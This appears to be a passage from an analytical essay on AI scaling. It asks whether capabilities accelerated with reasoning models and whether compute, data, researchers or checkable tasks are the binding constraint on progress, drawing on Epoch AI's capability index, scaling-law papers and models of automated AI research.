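The experiment by Patel and Han covers only pretraining, while a capability index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also reflects reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length.

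Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this is a real change of pace. The report fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each predicted the following months. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best described the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of maths benchmarks. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The report found no speed-up on WeirdML, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools.

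The speed-up is well supported for maths and programming, where programs can check the answers and developers can easily train with rewards. It may not extend much beyond these fields. WeirdML is weak evidence on this point because it has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. The three other measures aren't fully independent, since all rely heavily on code or maths.

The split also doesn't show what caused the speed-up. Epoch AI notes that more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months. All three use compute, but training compute figures don't include the compute used to generate long answers.

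### Points per tenfold increase in compute

The ECI also gives a rough way to estimate how much of the gain comes from more compute alone. Meta trained the three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so their training compute differs mainly because of their size. In Epoch AI's data, the model with 8 billion parameters scores 115.4, the 70 billion model scores 125.5 and the 405 billion model scores 129.0. The largest model therefore scores 13.6 points more than the smallest with 51 times the compute, or about 8 points per tenfold increase. The gain per tenfold increase fell from 10.8 points between the two smaller models to 4.6 between the two larger ones.

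Claude's score rose by 20.7 points between 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026. At 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, compute would have had to grow almost 400-fold to explain the whole rise. If Fable 5 stayed under 10^26 FLOP, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have used less than 3 × 10^23, under 3% of the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V4. That is very unlikely for a model close to the frontier in 2025. Reasoning models might gain more from extra compute than the Llama models did, which would lower the figure of 400, but the gain per tenfold increase would have to be far larger for compute to be the main cause.

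Comparing models with known compute leads to the same conclusion. Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, scored 146.9 in July 2025. The seven Claude models in Epoch AI's data released between February and July 2026 all score 5 to 16 points higher. If McCandlish's statement holds for most of them, most had less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.2 in April 2026 with about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. The error margins of these two models overlap, so it is safest to treat their scores as equal.

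A fiftyfold reduction in compute over nine months is far more than the 1.9-fold a year that Patel and Han found. Some of the difference comes from the choice of models, because Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute for its score. The figure for DeepSeek also leaves out reinforcement learning, which accounted for about half of Grok 4's compute. Doubling DeepSeek's compute to allow for this would still leave a 25-fold reduction.

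However, index points aren't a fixed unit. Fable 5 scores 169.9 on the AECI, more than 7 points higher than on Epoch AI's index, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores nearly the same on both. Between those models, Claude improved by about 23 points a year on the AECI but only 16 on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic tests Claude with its best internal settings, and the two indices may use different benchmarks for the strongest models. This gap changes the estimate of how fast AI is improving, but not the conclusion that compute accounts for the smaller part of Claude's gain.

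### A hard benchmark that moved fast

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

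Steady progress could produce most of a jump like this, even though it looks like a sudden acceleration. At 14 points a year, the ECI rises by about 15 points in 13 months. Nobody has published the Remote Labor Index's slope on the ECI scale, but those 15 points would take a score from 2.5% to 38% if the slope were as steep as ARC-AGI's (0.21), and only to 8% if it were as shallow as WeirdML's (0.08). In either case, the benchmark was still on the flat lower part of its curve in 2025.

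Steady progress explains the latest step less well. In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, scored about 21%, roughly the same as GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high, although its pretraining loss is only 2.5% lower than that of Opus 5.5 and its AECI score only two points higher. At ARC-AGI's slope, a two-point gain in AECI would have raised the score from 21% to 29%. The remaining 12 percentage points must come from something that neither the loss nor the index captures, such as training aimed at this kind of work or a setting that let the model work longer on each project.

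## Does slow growth show that compute is the binding constraint?

The argument that compute limits AI progress usually has this form:

1. Performance on hard tasks grows with a small exponent in compute.
2. Nothing else can shift the curve quickly.
3. Compute can't keep multiplying at its recent rate.
4. Progress will therefore slow, and compute will be the binding constraint.

Compute is the binding constraint if adding more of it would help progress more than adding more of any other input. Only the argument's second premise compares compute with other inputs, so the argument depends more on that premise than on the small exponent, which gets most of the attention.

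### Small exponents as a wall

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) compare language models with scientific simulations. In a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity from random samples, the error falls with an exponent of 1/2, so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times the compute. Scientists already consider that a lot. With an exponent of 0.1, at the top of Kaplan's range, the same cut takes 10^10 times the resources, and with the compute exponent of 0.05, it takes 10^20 times. Coveney and Succi conclude that scaling can't make language models reliable enough for most scientific work.

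Ord makes a similar point in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, an exponent of 0.05 means the required compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Ord calls this a paradox because the results were still impressive. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the previous model, which by Kaplan's exponent lowers the loss by only 19%, yet each was much more capable than the last.

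That is also the best objection to the first premise, since a modest fall in loss can make a large difference to what a model can do. For example, in the one study that isolated the effect of compute, task length rose as roughly the 0.45 power of compute. Coveney and Succi partly concede the objection. They call loss a "pseudo-metric" because mispredicting a word often does no harm, and say their argument doesn't cover reasoning models, which have driven much of the progress since then.

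*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the argument using MMLU-Pro scores. On the flat part of its fitted curve, ten times the compute adds only one or two points. But the curve levels off near 95%, so a gain of 1.5 points for a model at 90% closes 30% of the remaining gap. With an exponent of 1/6, ten times the compute removes about the same share of the reducible loss.

Critics of Coveney and Succi replied that Kaplan's exponents are small only because they ignore the loss floor. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, answer that scaling still brings slow improvement when the floor is included. Even if the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 1/3, the total loss soon falls with a much smaller slope on a log-log plot. For instance, if the floor is a tenth of the starting loss, it makes up half of the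 total once the resource being scaled has grown 729-fold.

The calculation is correct, but the slope of the total loss is a poor measure of how much more of the resource an improvement requires. In that example, halving the total loss would mean removing all the reducible loss, which no amount of the resource can do, while halving the reducible loss takes eight times as much of the resource. Succi and colleagues also argue that the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent dimensions in the data, so any dataset with d above 40 has an exponent below 0.1. But they introduce 4/d as a lower bound, so the exponent could be much larger.

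The first premise therefore holds for pretraining loss, because even with an exponent of 1/6, halving the reducible part of the loss takes 64 times the compute. For hard tasks, whether the premise holds depends on how one measures performance.

### Can better methods shift the curve?

Ord defends something close to the second premise by pointing out that better algorithms usually change only the coefficient of the scaling law. If the next gain takes 100 times as much compute, it will still take 100 times as much after a year of research makes all training three times as efficient.

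However, a shift that happens every year is as useful as more compute. If methods become three times as compute-efficient each year, in less than four years the gain is equivalent to having 64 times the compute. That is enough to halve the reducible loss without more hardware if the scaling exponent is 1/6.

Estimates of how quickly training methods improve vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. It also cites estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year for all stages of training together. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, methods would contribute 41% of the growth in effective compute at the low end of that range and 72% at the high end.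 Both shares are too large to fit the claim that only compute improves performance quickly.

A better defence of the premise is that progress in methods itself depends on compute. Much research on architecture, for example, removes obstacles to using more compute. A larger network helps only if signals can pass through all its layers without fading or growing out of control, and if the optimizer keeps making progress throughout a long training run. Researchers addressed these problems with better optimizers, normalisation and residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input. The problems are often mild in small networks but severe in large ones. On this view, the transformer mattered mainly because it let developers use far more compute effectively.

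This fits the evidence that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew with scale, but it only partly supports the second premise. Until researchers removed those obstacles, extra compute would have achieved little, so the missing method was the binding constraint. New obstacles could appear at larger scales.

### Can compute keep multiplying?

The third premise is the hardest to dispute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) attributes the roughly fivefold yearly growth in training compute to a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in hardware efficiency per dollar and a yearly increase in spending of about 3.6-fold. If spending kept growing at that pace, a training run that costs $1 billion today would be followed four years later by one that costs about $160 billion.

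Growth could continue for a while if revenue from AI pays for it. Ord suggests that revenue may rise much faster than technical measures of quality, so each generation of models could fund the next. That could last until developers run short of something they can't quickly buy more of, such as electricity or chips.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its own spending to estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. Under these projections, compute keeps growing at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2029 on the existing trend, but in 2033 with the slowdown. At 80% reliability, the delay grows to seven years, because that milestone is further off and more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period.

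These delays come from a simple model. The time horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, which improves at the rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, λ sets how much experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the long run, the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiment compute grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If spending stopped growing and only hardware improved, at 1.4-fold a year, the time horizon would grow about a fifth as fast, and its doubling time would rise from seven months to nearly three years.

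The model isn't evidence that compute is the binding constraint, because it assumes that experiment compute is the only input to research. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers as a second input. Suppose that training compute and better methods have contributed equally so far, that researchers account for half the growth in methods, and that their number keeps growing as fast as compute used to. Halving the growth of compute would then slow the time horizon's growth by 37.5% instead of 50%. The slowdown is still large, but its size depends on the assumption about researchers.

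The dates may already be too late. If GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person a week, as Faisal reports, month-long tasks are about two doublings away, or some seven months at the latest pace. AI could therefore pass this milestone before the projected slowdown has any effect. This doesn't refute the link between compute and progress, because the slowdown hasn't started.

### Why the exponent does not identify the constraint

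*Meek Models* uses small exponents to argue that a compute advantage will eventually matter less. It compares a leading developer, whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better hardware and from methods that become 2.8 times as efficient each year. With the original Chinchilla exponent of 0.155, the leader's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the leader spends 70 times as much. After ten years the leader spends over 300,000 times as much, but the gap in loss has shrunk to about 0.09.

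The peak comes later if the exponent is smaller, after about ten years with Kaplan's value. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are also unsure whether the result holds when models learn from reinforcement learning or synthetic data instead of a fixed body of human text. Fogelson and colleagues later showed that the leader can keep its advantage on measures with no upper limit, such as task length. But if diminishing returns are strong enough to make a huge lead in spending nearly worthless, they are a poor reason to call compute the most valuable thing to add.

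How much the loss falls depends on which inputs grow, as well as on the exponent. Suppose that the size and data exponents are both 1/3, and that limited size and limited data each account for half of the reducible loss. Doubling both size and data multiplies each half by 2^(−1/3), or 0.794, which cuts the reducible loss by 21%. Doubling size alone cuts it by only 10%, because the half due to limited data doesn't change. For the same reason, even an infinitely large model would remove only half of the reducible loss.

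How a developer divides extra compute between model size and data hardly matters when the increase is small, but it matters more when the increase is large. Doubling compute removes 10.3% of the reducible loss if all the extra compute goes into size, and 10.9% if the developer splits it evenly between size and data. With 64 times the compute, the reductions are 37.5% and 50%.

Now compare this developer with two others whose exponents are the same but whose shortages differ.

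| Share of reducible loss due to limited data | Cut from doubling size | Cut from doubling data | Cut from doubling both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.6% | 2.1% | 20.6% |
| 50% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 20.6% |
| 90% | 2.1% | 18.6% | 20.6% |

The last column is the same in every row. Someone who only observed size and data growing together would measure the same exponent for all three developers, although the first mainly needs larger models and the third mainly needs more text. If the third developer can't get more text and doubles its compute by training a larger model, the reducible loss falls by only 2%.

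The middle row describes compute-optimal training in Liu and Gore's theory, where half of the reducible loss comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth. More compute can reduce all three, so it is reasonable to suspect that compute is the binding constraint in that case. This is because the developer has balanced the inputs and can still expand them all, not because of the size of the exponent.

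The imbalance matters even more under some theories. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a scaling law in which performance is limited by either training data or model capacity, whichever is scarcer. If that limit were strict, adding more of the other would not improve performance.

### Unique data

The standard formula treats every training token as new. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) separates the two things that its D combines:

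training tokens = unique tokens × number of passes over them

Developers can use more compute to train on the same text repeatedly, but they may not be able to find more unique text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training datasets grow 2.5-fold a year. In compute-optimal training, data grows as the square root of compute, or about 2.2-fold a year when compute grows fivefold. Data has therefore kept up so far, but another hundredfold increase in compute would require ten times as much text.

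A shortage of text would matter less if Liu and Gore are right that training steps are the real limit, because developers could keep reusing any dataset that is varied enough.

However, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) finds that standard training methods overfit after too many passes over the same text, meaning that the model starts to memorise that text and gets worse at predicting new text. Stronger regularization, which discourages memorising, makes repetition more useful, and so does combining the predictions of several models. These results support a weaker version of Liu and Gore's view, in which developers can get more from the same text if they also change the training method.

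If steps are the limit, time could become a constraint too. Developers can process more text per step by using larger batches, but Liu and Gore say that the learning rate should then rise only as the square root of the batch size. Quadrupling the batch with the same number of steps therefore uses four times the data but helps only as much as doubling the steps. It cuts the loss from incomplete training by 21%, whereas quadrupling the steps would cut it by 37%. A developer with plenty of chips and text but only three months for a training run could be short of steps.

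Compute can also produce data. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that simulations, AI agents' interactions and improved model outputs could make a data shortage "a friction but not a fundamental blocker". In that case, running out of human text would increase the demand for compute. The shortage would limit progress most in fields where the quality of generated data is hard to check.

### Researchers and experiments

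A developer can be short of compute even if its largest training run is modest. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

It is unclear whether more researchers could make up for fewer experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff. This elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to staff when their relative price changes by 1%. A value above 1 means each input can largely replace the other, while zero means the two are useful only in fixed proportions,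 like left and right shoes.

The first model counts all research compute equally and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so researchers could replace a lot of compute. The second assumes that useful experiments must grow in size with the largest models. If training runs and research compute both grow tenfold, the developer can run no more of these experiments than before. This model gives an elasticity of about zero, so hiring more researchers without running more experiments would achieve little or nothing.

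These estimates rest on only 27 yearly observations and a guess about research compute. Whitfill and Wu assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. The ratio looks very different from the 90% share for experiments that Cunningham and colleagues cite, perhaps because the two sources define training differently.

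The answer depends largely on how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. Small runs are enough for many design choices, but some differences between architectures show up only at scale.

AI could supply the missing researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports estimated returns to research of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI. If returns are above 1, progress could keep accelerating once AI does the research, unless a shortage of compute stops it. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9% per point since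 coding agents appeared, though they think it is rising. AI progress therefore probably still needs growing inputs from outside.

Compute and labour are also becoming harder to separate. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If software agents do more of the research, a shortage of researchers becomes partly a shortage of compute to run the agents.

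### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers can be graded and that the model sometimes solves. More compute allows more attempts, but it doesn't provide a reliable way to grade a legal strategy or a research plan. This fits the faster recent progress in mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to check.

Constraints other than compute could also slow the automation of AI research. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewees named several possible constraints on automating their work, including data, which came up in five interviews. Two participants thought the hard part of new ideas is validating them, because AI can generate plenty but has trouble telling good ones from bad.

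Cunningham and colleagues show how a process that doesn't improve can limit the overall gain in efficiency. If training needs two processes that each take half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total compute needed falls to 55% of what it was, so training becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. However much AI improves that process, the overall gain can't exceed a factor of two unless the other one improves too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

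A shortage of checkable tasks can look like a shortage of compute. If a developer keeps training on the same problems, each increase in compute improves the model less as it approaches a ceiling. New problems or better grading would then help more than additional compute, but a plot of scores against compute alone wouldn't show this.

### What would identify the binding input

The direct test is to change one input at a time, hold the others fixed and compare the gains per dollar. For pretraining, that means training one model with more parameters, one with more unique text and one with more passes over the same text. Cost matters because doubling a cheap input may be a better use of money than slightly increasing an expensive one, even if it produces a smaller gain.

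Spending patterns provide indirect evidence. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the rest was mostly compute, 1% more compute would add about twice as much research effort as 1% more researchers.

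But under the same assumption, the last dollar spent on either input has the same effect. If it didn't, the company could do better by moving money from one to the other. So no single input is the binding constraint for a company that can freely buy all of them. An input becomes binding when the company can't get more of it at the going price, for example because chip factories are fully booked or few people have the right skills. Spending shares also reflect managers' beliefs, which may be wrong.

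A company could learn more by randomly giving some teams extra compute and others extra staff. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive, and suggest a cheaper version that uses AI agents instead of extra staff. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The figures below are invented to show how to read the answers.

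| Gain from twice the researchers | Gain from twice the compute | Gain from both | Likely constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 65% | compute |
| 60% | 5% | 65% | researchers |
| 5% | 5% | 70% | both together |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | something else, such as data or checkable tasks |

Public data could also help, but only if it separates the effect of compute from the effects of other inputs. The recent fall in OpenAI's loss doesn't, because OpenAI probably changed its methods and the size of its training runs at about the same time. The slowdown in compute growth that OpenAI projects for around 2028 would be a better test if its research staff, data and use of AI agents kept growing. If growth in time horizons then slowed in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues predict, that would be strong evidence that compute is the binding constraint, while continued growth at the old rate would be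 strong evidence against it.
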